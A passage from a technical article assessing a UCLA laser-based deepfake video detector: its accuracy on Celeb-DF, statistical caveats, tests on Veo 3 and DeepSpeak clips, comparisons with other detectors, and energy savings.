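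Digital detectors can also be fast. NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector, announced at the SIGGRAPH 2026 conference, runs on graphics chips and analyses clips frame by frame. It takes 22 milliseconds, according to Videomaker's *NVIDIA’s deepfake detector scores video in 22 milliseconds*. If that is the time for a whole clip, the detector could check about 45 clips a second one at a time, and more if the chip processes several in parallel. The UCLA display needs about 17 milliseconds per pattern, plus encoding time, but each pattern yields 15 verdicts.

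### Fitting in more videos

Kashani and colleagues expect throughput to grow with the area of the optics. For the optical stage, this follows from the geometry, since a display twice as wide and twice as tall, with pixels of the same size, would have room for 60 channels. The encoder would still have four times as many frames to process. The 18-video experiment doesn't test whether throughput grows with area, because it fit more channels into the same area. Such proportional growth isn't unusual, since ten graphics cards can also process about ten times as many videos as one.

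Wider optics would also make the edge problem harder, because the lenses would have to handle light from further off their axis. The camera's sensor is already too small for 15 channels without an extra lens, although separate light sensors for each channel could replace the camera's sensor. Ju (2023), in *Scalable Optical Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Free-Space Optics*, proposed arrays of lenses and more uniform lighting to overcome the scaling limits of an earlier type of optical network and reduce cross-talk. Ju's design can use incoherent light, in which the waves have no stable phase relationship, but the UCLA decoder can't because it relies on stable interference to turn delays into brightness.

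Other optical computers process more data by running faster. *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* describes one that uses small, fast lasers for the changing inputs and a display for the network's weights, so the display seldom has to change. The UCLA display carries the inputs, so it needs a new pattern for every batch.

It is also possible to send several signals through the same space. *Orbital angular momentum multiplexing diffractive neural networks for high-capacity optical inference* (2026) describes a network that uses twisted beams. Going once around the axis of such a beam, the phase runs through a whole number of cycles, $\ell$, so the wave contains the factor $e^{i\ell\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle around the axis. For two beams with different numbers of twists,

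$$\int_0^{2\pi} e^{i\ell_1\theta}\,e^{-i\ell_2\theta}\,d\theta = 0$$

This means suitable optics can separate the beams even if they overlap completely. In the experiment, ten kinds of twisted beam carried recognition tasks covering 40 categories of digits, letters and clothing, with an average accuracy of 86.8%. The researchers calculate that the design could extend to 40 kinds of beam with ten categories each. The accuracy isn't comparable with the UCLA result because the tasks and number of categories differ. The twisted beams also need trained diffractive layers to sort them, whereas the 15-video detector needs only lenses and empty space.

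## What does the 98% accuracy figure measure?

The 97.79% accuracy figure is the share of correct verdicts in 21,000 test cases. The UCLA team produced these cases by running 210 Celeb-DF videos through the laser set-up 100 times each. The fake test videos were made with the same software as the fakes in the training data, and they show people who also appear in that data. The figure therefore mostly measures how well the system recognises one kind of face swap in footage similar to its training data.

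### The Celeb-DF videos

In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to replace earlier collections in which many deepfakes had visible seams or mismatched skin colours. A detector could do well on such fakes and still fail on the better ones circulating online. The version that the UCLA team used, Celeb-DF v2, contains 590 real and 5,639 fake videos, with over two million frames in all. Version 1 had only 795 fakes (Li, Yang and colleagues, *Celeb-DF (v2)*). The real videos are YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities. Clips average about 13 seconds at 30 frames a second.

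The makers swapped faces between the celebrities with an improved autoencoder, which compresses every face with one shared network and rebuilds it with a separate network for each celebrity. Basic versions produce faces of 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels, and the makers raised this to 256 by 256. They also varied the colours of the training faces at random so the network learned to reproduce the colours of its input. They then adjusted the finished face to match the footage and used a larger, softer-edged mask to cover the original face more completely. To reduce flicker, they smoothed the positions of facial landmarks from one frame to the next.

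The celebrities are unrepresentative of the public. Li and colleagues describe 88.1% of them as Caucasian, 6.8% as African American and 5.1% as Asian, which means about four African American and three Asian celebrities. If the real videos in the UCLA test had the same mix, only about five would show an Asian celebrity, too few to tell whether the detector wrongly flags one group more often than another.

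The official test portion has 518 videos, 178 real and 340 fake, according to the survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022). The UCLA team used 105 of each. The team doesn't explain in the preprint how it chose them, or why it left out the other 73 real videos even though the detector makes most of its mistakes on real videos.

### From 210 videos to 21,000 verdicts

In each round of testing, the software drew 12 new random frames from every video, shuffled the videos and arranged them in 14 batches of 15. A hundred rounds produced 1,400 phase patterns, one per batch, and 21,000 verdicts, half of them on real videos. Optics & Photonics News mistook 15 videos for the whole test set, but 15 videos would fill only one pattern, and a single error among them would lower the accuracy to 93.3%.

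The numbers of errors in this table follow from the percentages that Kashani and colleagues report.

| | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.12% | 97.79% |
| Sensitivity | 99.91% | 99.86% |
| Specificity | 96.31% | 95.72% |
| Fakes missed, out of 10,500 cases | about 9 | about 15 |
| Real videos flagged, out of 10,500 cases | about 387 | about 449 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy across channels | 0.28 points | 0.62 points |
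| Standard deviation of specificity across channels | 0.63 points | 1.37 points |

The preprint gives the experimental accuracy as 97.79% ± 0.62%, where the 0.62 is how much the 15 channels differed from one another, not a margin of error. Because each channel judged only about 700 real cases, chance alone would make specificity vary by about 0.7 or 0.8 points between equally good channels. Specificity varied by roughly that much among the simulated channels and by nearly twice as much among the experimental ones, so the physical optics did make some channels worse than others.

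### Why the errors fall on real videos

The simulated detector was already about 40 times as likely to flag a real video as to miss a fake, so this imbalance comes mainly from the trained encoder and the choice of threshold. The physical set-up added only about 60 false alarms and six missed fakes.

One possible cause is the mix of training videos, since Celeb-DF has almost ten fakes for every real video. A network that learns to estimate probabilities from such a mix also learns that most videos are fake. If $x$ stands for a video's features, and $N_{\text{fake}}$ and $N_{\text{real}}$ for the numbers of training videos, an ideally trained network would arrive at

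$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(x\mid \text{fake})}{p(x\mid \text{real})} + \ln\frac{N_{\text{fake}}}{N_{\text{real}}}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the video. The second is a constant, about 2.3 for Celeb-DF as a whole, that shifts every score towards "fake". With a threshold of zero, such a network would classify a video as real only if the video's features were at least 9.6 times as common among real videos as among fakes. Developers can prevent this by training the network on equal numbers of real and fake videos, but the UCLA team doesn't report in the preprint whether it did this. Another possible cause is that all the fakes share the traces of one production process, while real videos vary in lighting, sharpness and compression, and some may resemble a swap.

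The preprint gives no results for individual videos, so the 449 false alarms could come from four or five real videos that the detector flagged almost every time, or from all 105 real videos, each flagged about four times in a hundred. If the errors were spread across all the videos, an operator could remove most of them by running each video several times and taking the majority verdict, but this wouldn't help if the same few videos caused them. The detector missed fakes only about 15 times in total, so it can't have missed any one fake in more than about 15 of its 100 rounds, and a majority verdict would have caught all 105.

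### How well the scores separate

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so Kashani and colleagues also report two measures that don't. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake video scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The experimental value was close to 1 in every channel.

The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest value of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at any threshold. Its experimental average was 0.9733, with a standard deviation of 0.0042 across the channels.

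The distance measures how little the two groups of scores overlap, not how far apart they are. The distance would be 1 if every real video scored −0.01 and every fake +0.01, just as it would with scores of −0.5 and +0.5, but a slight disturbance could change the verdicts only in the first case. The typical scores of real and fake videos were closer together in the experiment than in the simulation, so the real device has less room for error than the simulated one, even though its distance is still close to 1.

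### How precise is the result?

Drawing new frames from the same videos shows how much the choice of frames matters, but gives little information about how the detector would do on other videos. An average Celeb-DF clip has about 390 frames, so 100 draws of 12 frames would use around 96% of them at least once. Further draws would mostly repeat frames already used.

Statisticians account for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

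$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the real videos, $n$ is 105 and $m$, the number of draws from each, is 100. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly verdicts on the same video agree between draws, beyond what the overall error rate would produce. If each video got the same verdict whichever frames were drawn, $\rho$ would be 1 and the effective sample size 105. If errors occurred at random, regardless of the video, $\rho$ would be 0 and the effective sample size 10,500. A $\rho$ of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of only about 208.

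A 95% confidence interval shows what this means for the results. If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples of videos and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula for such an interval works badly near 100%, and for the detector's sensitivity it gives an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's formula avoids the problem:

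$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the effective sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The next table shows the formula applied to the experimental results, first counting each video once and then treating every case as independent.

| | Measured | Each video counted once | Every case independent |
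|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 95.72% | 90.0–98.2% | 95.3–96.1% |
| Sensitivity | 99.86% | 96.2–100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Accuracy | 97.79% | 94.8–99.1% | 97.6–98.0% |

The wider intervals are safer to rely on. On new videos of the same kind, the detector might wrongly flag about 2% to 10% of real ones. These intervals could be somewhat too wide, since the verdict on a borderline video probably varies with the frames. They could also be too narrow, because several test videos may show the same celebrity, and the detector may repeat its errors on the same face.

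A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the design of the test. For each version of the system, Kashani and colleagues report the configuration that performed best. If they compared configurations on the test videos, the best configuration's score would be slightly too high, because part of its lead would be due to luck. They don't say in the preprint which videos they used for the comparison. Sampling error affects their comparison of simulation and experiment less, because both used the same 210 videos.

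### Familiar faces

The makers of Celeb-DF split the dataset into training and test portions by video, not by person, so the same people can appear in both. *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), a study of what deepfake detectors learn, reports that every fake in the official test portion shares an identity with the training data. For each test fake that puts person A's face on person B, the training portion contains other fakes with the same pair of people. Most test fakes were also made from a real video that is in the training portion.

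This matters because detectors learn to recognise people even when they are trained only to tell real from fake. In *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2022), researchers froze detectors trained this way and trained a simple classifier on their internal features. The classifier could identify the people in the images. The researchers argue that this identity information makes real and fake images easier to separate within one dataset but tends to mislead the detector on others. For example, a swapped face may be a recognisable blend of two celebrities, and a detector that has seen the same blend labelled "fake" can classify it without finding any trace of forgery.

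The effect can be large. *Pulse or Provenance?* trained a detector based on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, on Celeb-DF++, a larger successor to Celeb-DF. The detector scored 0.759 without the training fakes that shared a pair of people with a test fake, against 0.819 without the same number of training videos chosen at random. Another kind of overlap lowered scores instead. This could happen when a test fake closely resembles the real video it came from, which the detector has learned to call "real". The study concludes that the official division favours some detectors and penalises others, so these results don't show how much the UCLA figure would change with unfamiliar people.

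*Nearly Solved?* (2024) describes a test that divided another dataset more strictly. Whenever two actors appeared together in a fake, all videos of either actor went into the same portion. Dividing Celeb-DF this way would mean discarding many fakes, because its makers swapped faces between so many pairs of celebrities. If they had swapped every pair equally often, setting aside 12 of the 59 celebrities for testing would still leave about 220 test fakes in which neither person appears in the training videos, twice as many as the UCLA team used.

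Testing on unfamiliar people would not make the fakes more varied. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), from the same team as Celeb-DF, acknowledges that the original dataset contains only one deepfake method and is therefore insufficient for judging how well a detector generalises. The successor dataset has 22 methods.

### Other detectors on Celeb-DF

Celeb-DF is known as a hard test largely because researchers usually train detectors on a different dataset before testing them on Celeb-DF. Li and colleagues tested nine existing methods this way, some in several versions. None had an AUROC above 65.5% on single frames. One version of Xception, a widely used image network, scored 99.7% on fakes from the same dataset as its training data and 48.2% on Celeb-DF, which is no better than guessing.

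Rana and Sung (2026), in *DYMAPIA*, report much higher scores for some of the same methods, most likely because they trained them on Celeb-DF.

| Detector | AUROC in Li and colleagues' test | Accuracy in Rana and Sung's test |
|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 54.8% | 91.97% |
| MesoInception | 53.6% | 93.20% |
| Capsule | 57.5% | 98.89% |
| Xception | 65.5% (best version) | 98.96% |

The gap between the two columns is too wide for their different measures to explain. The UCLA system also trained on Celeb-DF, so its 97.79% should be compared with the right-hand column, where it is unremarkable. Rana and Sung report 99.98% accuracy for their own detector, which looks for irregularities in texture, edges, motion and frequency content. Its final classifier has fewer than 14,000 adjustable weights. Two older detectors in their comparison, Face X-ray and F3Net, also exceed 99.6%.

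The 99.98% figure needs some caution. Rana and Sung report a precision (the share of positive results that are correct) of 99.61% and a recall (sensitivity) of 99.39%. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and must lie between them. These figures give an F1 of 99.50%, but Rana and Sung report 99.96%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. They also don't describe how they divided Celeb-DF into training and test videos.

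They also don't give the proportion of fakes in their test, which greatly affects accuracy. A detector that called every Celeb-DF video fake would be 90.5% accurate on that dataset. With the sensitivity and specificity from the laser experiment, the UCLA system would be about 99.5% accurate on the same mix, compared with 97.79% on equal numbers of real and fake videos. A score above 99% on a different test therefore doesn't prove that another detector is better.

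The fairest comparison is with the team's own deep digital decoder, at 98.24%. Its 0.45-point lead amounts to about one video in 210, which is too small to show which is more accurate. Dumé describes the system, whose novelty is its hardware, as using less energy than digital networks "with similar performance".

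## Does it catch newer and harder fakes?

Celeb-DF dates from 2019, and the tools for making fakes have changed a great deal since then, so the UCLA team also tested the system on two other kinds of fake. After a short round of extra training, the laser set-up was right 94.80% of the time on clips from Google's text-to-video model Veo 3. On DeepSpeak, a collection with more convincing face swaps, accuracy in the preprint was only about 77% without diffractive layers and about 88% with two simulated layers.

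### The Veo 3 test

Kashani and colleagues based the generated clips on real Celeb-DF videos. They had GPT-5, a large language model, describe each person's appearance and pose, the lighting, the setting and how the scene changed over time. Veo 3 then generated new clips from these descriptions. The descriptions didn't name anyone, so the clips show invented people who roughly match a celebrity's description. The source videos were all interviews, so the test doesn't cover generated scenes without people, which the developers of the rival detector UNITE aimed to detect.

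Before the test, the team fine-tuned the detector by briefly continuing its training on 50 Veo 3 videos, using less than 1% of a full training pass. The two figures may describe the same amount of training, since 50 videos are about 0.9% of the roughly 5,700 in Celeb-DF's training portion. The team did not change the optics.

The test followed the Celeb-DF procedure, with 105 real and 105 fake videos and 100 random draws of frames, for a total of 21,000 verdicts. The error counts and the last row of this table follow from the other figures.

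| Bench results, 15 videos per pass | Celeb-DF | Veo 3, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.79% | 94.80% |
| Sensitivity | 99.86% | 97.61% |
| Specificity | 95.72% | 92.00% |
| Fakes missed, out of 10,500 cases | about 15 | about 251 |
| Real videos flagged, out of 10,500 cases | about 449 | about 840 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.9733 | 0.9087 |
| Best accuracy at any threshold | 98.67% | 95.44% |

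The simulation gave 95.32%, so the real optics again lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Most errors were still false alarms, but the share of fakes that got through rose about seventeenfold, from 0.14% to 2.39%. For a first filter, this is the more serious change because nobody checks the videos it passes.

The real clips apparently came from Celeb-DF again. If they were the same 105 as before, the fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged nearly twice as many of them as the original version, which had classified most of them correctly.

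The version that handles 18 videos per pass reached 95.16%. It beat the 15-video version by less than one video in 210, too small a difference to show which is better. Counting each video once, as for Celeb-DF, gives a 95% confidence interval of 90.9–97.1% for the 15-video version's accuracy and 92.6–99.3% for its sensitivity.

The detector scored 94.80% on Veo 3 clips after fine-tuning, so this should not be presented as a score on fakes from an unfamiliar generator. Kashani and colleagues describe their results as "strong generalization", but researchers normally use that term for performance on kinds of material absent from training, which the Veo 3 test doesn't measure. Optics & Photonics News more accurately describes the system as able to adapt to such content. The preprint gives no Veo 3 score from before the fine-tuning, although the team could have obtained one by running the original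 detector on the same clips.

### How other detectors do without retraining

Results for other detectors suggest that the missing score would be much lower. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) tested detectors on clips from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, which can produce videos of a particular real person. The test used 12 real and 12 generated clips of each of three well-known people. The table compares each detector's AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%, on these clips with its average on four older deepfake collections. None of the detectors had trained on Sora 2 clips or on the older collections.

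| Detector | Four older collections | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AltFreezing | 90.3% | 27.3% |
| LipForensics | 88.9% | 46.3% |
| DFD-FCG | 91.0% | 48.6% |
| ForensicsAdapter | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| EFFORT | 89.7% | 67.8% |
| ExposeAnyone | 95.2% | 94.4% |

The first five detectors all learned from face manipulations, either real examples or imitations that their developers synthesised. They did fairly well on unfamiliar face manipulations, but on Sora 2 three of them did worse than guessing. Three tools for spotting images from diffusion models did little better, and the best scored 71.3%. The UCLA encoder also learned from face swaps, so there is no obvious reason it would have avoided this problem with Veo 3.

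Training on a wide range of generators reduces the drop in performance on new ones. In *Omni-Fake*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million real and fake samples, with fakes from more than 30 methods, and a separate test collection whose generators don't appear in the training data. They trained detectors on the first collection and tested a few for each type of material on the second. On videos of a person speaking to the camera, the F1 score averaged over real and fake clips fell from 86.7% on familiar generators to 71.6% on new ones for the detector RealForensics, and from 81.5% to 70.1% for LipForensics. The team's own detector, built on a large model that processes pictures and sound together, fell from 95.5% to 86.2%.

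People correctly judged 89% of the talking-head clips in the separate collection, compared with 94% in the main one. So clips that a detector misclassifies don't necessarily fool people, who may notice odd movements or speech that the software never learned to use.

Fine-tuning can also make a detector forget its earlier training. Li and colleagues trained their detector on sound, images, general videos and talking heads in turn, mixing in some of the earlier material at each stage. Reusing less than 5% of the old material slowed the forgetting but didn't prevent it. Reusing 10–15% worked best, while 30% interfered with learning the new material. The UCLA team doesn't report whether its fine-tuning included any face swaps, or how well the fine-tuned detector still catches them. A platform would need to catch both kinds of fake, so it might have to run two versions of the encoder, which would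 double the most demanding part of the computation.

Kashani and colleagues acknowledge that more complex digital decoders, such as transformer-based ones, could generalise better from one dataset to another, but they left them out of their comparison because these decoders use much more energy.

### Differences between the two sets of files

Even the score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because the real and generated clips may differ in ways unrelated to forgery. Writing the descriptions from real videos was a sensible precaution because it made the two sets similar in content. The detector couldn't do well just by noticing, for example, that all the generated people stood outdoors.

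But the real and fake videos were produced differently. Someone filmed the Celeb-DF interviews and uploaded them to YouTube, which compresses videos. The Celeb-DF team then downloaded and processed them. The fakes came from Gemini, Google's public interface to Veo 3. Kashani and colleagues don't mention matching the two sets in resolution or compression.

Cropping and standardising the faces doesn't remove such differences. Suppose the software scales every face to a width of 200 pixels (an invented figure). The finest real detail in a face enlarged from 100 pixels would repeat every four pixels, while a face shrunk from 400 pixels could keep detail that repeats every two. A network could learn to tell them apart from sharpness alone. Video compression also discards fine detail and can leave faint block edges at regular intervals, which the encoder's Fourier branch is well suited to picking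 up.

The network could also have used the identities of the people in the clips as a shortcut. If the real clips came from Celeb-DF, they show celebrities whose faces appeared many times in the encoder's training data, while the generated clips show strangers. *Implicit Identity Leakage* showed that detectors can learn identities even when no one intends them to, so the fine-tuned network might have learned to treat an unfamiliar face as a sign of forgery.

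There is no direct evidence that the UCLA system uses any of these shortcuts, but the published test can't rule them out. The team could check by giving both sets the same resolution and compression settings, and by adding recent interviews with people who aren't in Celeb-DF. If the detector relies on file history, its errors would change on a real platform, where a Veo 3 clip that several users had downloaded and reposted would look more like an old YouTube interview, and a sharp new recording of a real person would look more like a Veo 3 clip.

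### Does it detect "fundamental physical features"?

The encoder, rather than the light, does nearly all of the extracting, but Kashani and colleagues' conclusion about "fundamental physical features" could still be true of the whole system. They argue that because the Veo 3 clips lack the traces of older fakes, a system that adapts to them after so little training can't just have memorised the marks of one editing process. But quick adaptation is weak evidence that the system relies on fundamental features.

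AltFreezing's result on Sora 2 shows why. Its AUROC of 27.3% means it usually rated real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. Reversing its scores would give 72.7%, better than any of the other older detectors. AltFreezing was therefore already picking up some difference between the clips, but its earlier training had led it to treat the real ones as fake. A few dozen labelled clips might be enough to correct that mistake without teaching the detector anything fundamental. The same could be true of the UCLA encoder, whose many features probably included some that happened to differ between Veo 3 clips and YouTube interviews.

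The system's accuracy was about 20 points lower on DeepSpeak than on Celeb-DF, which suggests that it doesn't detect a property shared by all generated video. If it did, it should also catch a new generator's clips without first seeing examples. Running the version fine-tuned on Veo 3 on Sora 2 clips, with no further training, would test this. The preprint doesn't include that experiment, nor does it include a test of the deep digital decoder on the Veo 3 clips, which would help show whether the optics contribute to the result.

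### Checking the person's movements

ExposeAnyone did well on Sora 2 because it checks whether the face in a video moves the way that person's face normally moves in speech, rather than looking for traces of forgery. Its developers, at the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, trained it only on real videos, so what it learned doesn't depend on any particular type of fake.

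The system first reduces the face in every frame to 53 numbers, 50 for the expression and three for the position of the jaw. Shiohara and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 445 hours of speech to predict these numbers from the sound. They then personalised the model for each person by adding a small set of weights and training them on genuine videos of that person. This takes about 15 minutes for eight short videos.

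To check a suspicious clip, the system adds random noise to the clip's sequence of expressions. It asks the model to work out what noise was added, once with the personal weights and once without, and compares the errors:

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_{\text{person}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_{\text{general}}\|^2}$$

$\epsilon$ is the noise, the two $\hat\epsilon$ are the model's estimates of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many noise samples. If the clip is genuine, knowing how the person talks should help the model estimate the noise, so the top of the fraction should be smaller than the bottom. A higher $A$ makes the clip more suspicious. The division matters because some sentences are harder to predict than others, whoever speaks them. Without it, the scores of real and fake clips overlapped too much to be useful.

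The Sora 2 test was small, however, with 12 real and 12 generated clips per person, so each AUROC comes from only 144 pairs. ExposeAnyone ranked all 144 pairs correctly for one person and 142 for another, but only 122 for the third, an AUROC of 84.7%. The average AUROC was nearly 95%, which 刘 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, mistakenly gives as the share of Sora 2 fakes that the system caught. That share would depend on the threshold.

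The method also needs genuine videos of whoever appears in the clip, and Shiohara and colleagues collected 40 for each person in the Sora 2 test. It couldn't judge the UCLA team's Veo 3 clips, because the people in them don't exist. Checking eight seconds of video takes 25 seconds on a powerful graphics chip, plus the time to extract the expressions. The method could help protect a politician or a presenter from impersonation, but it is far too slow and specialised to screen everything users upload.

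### Face swaps between lookalikes

The UCLA team's other test used DeepSpeak, a dataset created by Sarah Barrington, Matyas Bohacek and Hany Farid. It contains face swaps and lip-sync fakes, in which software alters a real person's mouth to fit new speech, though the preprint mentions only the swaps. Barrington and her colleagues chose the pairs for face swaps more carefully than Celeb-DF's makers did. They used the image model CLIP to find people who resemble each other, and swapped faces only between good matches. Kashani and colleagues write that the matching also took voices into account.

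A swap between lookalikes presumably needs less correction of skin colour and face shape, so it should leave fewer traces. It also makes the blend of two identities harder to notice, so a detector loses a clue it could use in Celeb-DF. The people in DeepSpeak also recorded themselves in more varied surroundings and gestured more freely, and its makers used several newer programs to generate the video and sound.

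DeepSpeak didn't test the detector on unfamiliar fakes either, because Kashani and colleagues list it among the datasets they used for both training and evaluation. So the version without diffractive layers had apparently trained on fakes of the same kind, but it still reached only about 77%.

The team then kept the encoder's design and added one or two trained layers to the optical path. One layer raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and two raised it to about 88%. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With two layers, specificity was about 24 points higher than with none, and sensitivity was about 2 points lower. These are simulation results, and the preprint doesn't describe any physical layers built for this detector. Simulations predicted the bench results well in the earlier tests, but those tests involved only lenses and empty space.

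### How much could a better threshold do?

Developers can often reduce false alarms more easily by moving the threshold, which the UCLA system always keeps at zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D$ shows how much this could help. It is the largest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1 across all thresholds, so with equal numbers of real and fake videos, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + D)/2$.

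The preprint doesn't give the mix of real and fake videos in the DeepSpeak test, but its figures are consistent with an equal split. A 24-point gain in specificity and a 2-point loss in sensitivity average out to an 11-point gain, which matches the team's reported gain in accuracy. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for the preprint's values of $D$.

| Diffractive layers | Accuracy with a threshold of zero | $D$ | Best accuracy at any threshold |
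|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 77% | 0.737 | 86.85% |
| One | about 87% | 0.761 | 88.05% |
| Two | about 88% | 0.793 | 89.65% |

Adding two layers raised the measured accuracy by 11 points, but raised the accuracy at the best threshold by only 2.8. With a better threshold, the version without layers could gain almost 10 points and come within about a point of the two-layer version's measured accuracy. Changing the threshold takes almost no computation, because the software only has to subtract a constant from each score. The full gain is unlikely, because a threshold chosen on separate videos would probably differ slightly from the best one for the test videos.

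The formula counts a missed fake and a false alarm as equally bad, although the difference matters for a screening tool. Raising the threshold to pass more real videos also lets more fakes through. The layers removed many false alarms while lowering sensitivity by only about 2 points, and a new threshold might not work as well. Suppose the version without layers catches 96% of fakes and passes 58% of real videos at a threshold of zero (invented rates that fit 77% accuracy). Its best threshold might change these rates to 86% and 87.7%. Accuracy would rise to almost 87%, but the system would miss 14% of fakes instead of 4%.

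The layers may be more useful for screening than the small rise in $D$ suggests. The team could settle this by comparing the specificity of all three versions at the same sensitivity, but the preprint doesn't report that comparison.

### Higher scores in the journal version

The journal version has considerably better results than the preprint. Optics & Photonics News reports 89.0% accuracy without layers and 95.8% with two, on a dataset of more challenging manipulations that is almost certainly DeepSpeak. The article doesn't explain the change or mention whether the team built the layers or simulated them again.

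If the journal's test also used equal numbers of real and fake videos, a better threshold can't account for the change by itself. Both figures are above the best accuracy that any threshold could have given in the preprint, which was 86.85% without layers and 89.65% with two. An accuracy of $A$ requires $D \ge 2A - 1$, so $D$ must be at least 0.780 without layers and 0.916 with two for the journal's results, compared with 0.737 and 0.793 in the preprint. The scores of real and fake videos must therefore overlap less than before. The team may have trained the system for longer or on more data, changed its design, or tested it on different clips.

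The journal's figures are the better guide to what the system can now do, and they make the layers look more useful in proportional terms. The layers cut the error rate by more than 60% in the journal, from 11.0% to 4.2%, and by roughly half in the preprint, from about 23% to 12%. It's still unclear how much of the 6.8-point gain a new threshold could have provided, because that depends on the journal's value of $D$ for the version without layers. If it is close to the minimum of 0.780, the threshold of zero was already nearly ideal and most of the gain came from the layers.

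Layers could also make the system harder to update. The version that adapted to Veo 3 had no trained parts in its optics, so the team only had to change software. Once a manufacturer has etched a layer, its relief is fixed. When a new generator appears, an operator would have to adapt the encoder to layers designed for older fakes or install new ones. The published tests don't cover this case, since the team added layers only for DeepSpeak and fine-tuned only the version without them.

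## How much energy does it save?

Replacing the digital decoder with light cuts the last stage's energy use by a factor of 9 to 27, but the whole detector's by only about 15–17%, because both versions need the same encoder, which uses most of the energy. The table shows Kashani and colleagues' estimates for one 12-frame video in millijoules (mJ). A one-watt device uses 1,000 mJ per second. The last column adds the encoder's 178.2 mJ to each decoder's energy use.

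| Decoder | Accuracy on Celeb-DF | Decoder alone | With the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, 15 videos per pass | 97.79% | 1.38–4.11 mJ | 179.6–182.3 mJ |
| Deep digital network | 98.24% | 37.36 mJ | 215.6 mJ |
| Decision trees | 62.62% | 0.007 mJ | 178.2 mJ |

The encoder performs about 2.7 billion operations per frame, and the team assumed that each one takes 5.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an NVIDIA graphics card. Multiplying these figures by 12 frames gives 178.2 mJ. If $E_{\text{enc}}$, $E_{\text{dig}}$ and $E_{\text{opt}}$ are the energies of the encoder, the deep digital decoder and the optical decoder, the share of energy that the optics save is

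$$\frac{E_{\text{dig}} - E_{\text{opt}}}{E_{\text{enc}} + E_{\text{dig}}}$$

The saving is 15.4% with the higher optical estimate and 16.7% with the lower one. Even a decoder that used no energy would save only 17.3%. Over a million videos, the optics would save 9 or 10 watt-hours, about what an LED bulb uses in an hour.

### A smaller encoder saves more than the optics

Removing convolutional layers from the encoder cut its energy use from 178.20 to 85.27 mJ per video, but lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points and specificity by 10.8 points. Sensitivity fell by less than 0.1 points. An even smaller encoder used 39.37 mJ and still had a sensitivity of 97.45%, but sensitivity alone isn't enough to judge it, because a detector that flagged every video would have a sensitivity of 100%.

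Using a smaller encoder cuts the optical version's energy use to 85.27 mJ per video. That saves about 93 mJ, more than two and a half times what the optics save. A fully digital detector with a smaller encoder and the deep digital decoder would need about 123 mJ, a third less than the optical version with the full-sized encoder, though probably with a similar loss of accuracy.

Using optics would save a larger share of the energy if the encoder shrank further. With the 39.37 mJ encoder, replacing the deep digital decoder with optics would cut total energy use by 43–47%, provided that the digital decoder couldn't shrink too.

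Kashani and colleagues consider the lower specificity acceptable because a second model would recheck the flagged videos, but rechecking also takes energy. If the second model needs 200 billion operations per video, each recheck takes 1,100 mJ at the team's figure of 5.5 picojoules per operation. Rechecking another 10.8% of real videos would then add about 119 mJ per real video on average, more than the smaller encoder saves. When nearly all videos are real, the smaller encoder saves energy overall only if the second model needs fewer than about 156 billion operations per video.

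The version that handles 18 videos per pass has a similar drawback. It lowers the optical decoder's energy by less than 1 mJ per video, to 1.15–3.43 mJ, because more videos share each pass. But it uses 16 frames per video, which raises the encoder's energy by 59 mJ per video, to 237.6 mJ.

### How the team estimated the energy

Kashani and colleagues calculated the optical decoder's energy from the typical power consumption of commercial parts.

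| Part | Power |
|---|---|
| Display and its electronics | 3.6–7 watts |
| Laser diode | up to 0.1 watts |
| 30 light sensors | 0.03–0.3 watts |
| Total | 3.73–7.40 watts |

They assumed that the display would show 120 to 180 patterns a second. Each pass then uses between 20.7 and 61.7 mJ, and dividing that by 15 videos gives the 1.38–4.11 mJ per video in the first table. The display uses about 95% of this energy.

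The display in the bench setup showed only 60 patterns a second. At that rate, the same parts would use 4.1–8.2 mJ per video, and the optical decoder's advantage over the deep digital one would fall to a factor of 4.5–9. The saving for the whole system would be about 14–15%. The setup also used a camera instead of the 30 separate sensors, and a camera probably draws more power.

These figures assume a full display that never waits for the encoder. The display and laser draw power continuously, so they use more energy per video when the system checks fewer videos each second. A chip that encodes 309 videos a second, as in the earlier throughput example, would leave the display waiting most of the time. The optical parts would then use 12–24 mJ per video, and the whole system would save only 6–12%. An operator could avoid this by sharing one display among several chips or by choosing a slower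 display that draws less power.

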